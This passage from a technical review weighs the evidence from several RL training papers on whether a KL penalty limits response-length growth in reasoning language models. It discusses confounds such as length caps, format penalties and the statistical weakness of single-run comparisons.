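None of the four papers reports changing the averaging along with the KL term. The averaging could still have unequal effects in the two runs, because the division affects right and wrong answers differently. If the KL penalty lowers accuracy, as it did for Hu and colleagues, it also changes how many responses the division tends to lengthen.

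Longer reasoning can also earn more reward, which pushes length up wherever long answers are more accurate. The comparisons can't hold this effect fixed because it depends on what the policy has learned. Hu and colleagues report longer responses when they trained on a larger and more varied set of problems, with no change in the KL term. Length also rose most clearly on AIME 2024 and a set of graduate-level science questions, both hard enough for extra reasoning to help.

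They also found that correct responses containing words such as "wait" or "recheck" were longer than the average response throughout training. This is weaker evidence that length helps, since a response that includes rechecking is likely to be longer whether or not it is right. Comparing right and wrong responses that both contain such words would be more informative.

In *Ring-Zero*, responses grew even on easy questions. Better accuracy can't explain much of that growth if the model already answers such questions correctly. The four comparisons don't separate easy questions from hard ones, so they don't show whether a KL penalty mainly limits growth on the easy ones or the hard ones.

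Length caps have the opposite effect and can hide growth. Suppose a policy has a small constant chance of stopping at each token and would average 5,000 tokens without a cap. With a cap of 8,192, its measured average is about 4,030. If the uncapped average doubles to 10,000, the measured average rises only to about 5,590, an increase of 39 per cent. Comparing two runs with the same cap will therefore understate the difference in length when both policies produce long responses.

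A cap can also act as a severe penalty. In the translation experiment, a response cut off at 1,024 tokens would lack its closing tag and receive a reward of −3 for bad formatting, compared with about 1.7 for a typical finished translation. This strongly discourages responses that reach the cap, without favoring shorter responses among those well below it.

Of these recipes, only that of Zhang and colleagues explicitly penalizes length, using DAPO's penalty for overlong responses. Hu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues describe no separate length term in the reward.

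### How far the evidence goes

These results don't show that a KL penalty restricts response growth to a statistically significant degree. If the penalty had no effect and two settings were run once each, the run with the smaller penalty would still have the longer responses half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared two settings and don't mention repeating the comparison. Hu and colleagues compared three, and the version without the penalty would have the longest responses a third of the time by chance.

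Three runs per setting are much better. If all three runs without the penalty ended with longer responses than all three with it, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 20. If Feng and colleagues repeated both settings three times, their experiment could not give a stronger result from the ranking alone.

The three papers agree, so it is fairly likely that a KL penalty limits length when responses would otherwise grow. The size of the effect is unclear and probably depends on β, where the penalty is placed and the number of training steps. The models had at most 7 billion parameters. Responses in the translation task had at most 1,024 tokens, so that result may not carry over to maths solutions many thousands of tokens long.

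Long reasoning can also develop with the penalty in place. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a weak KL penalty, which might have slowed the growth in response length, but Hu and colleagues describe the length as rising steadily during training, with no sign of levelling off.
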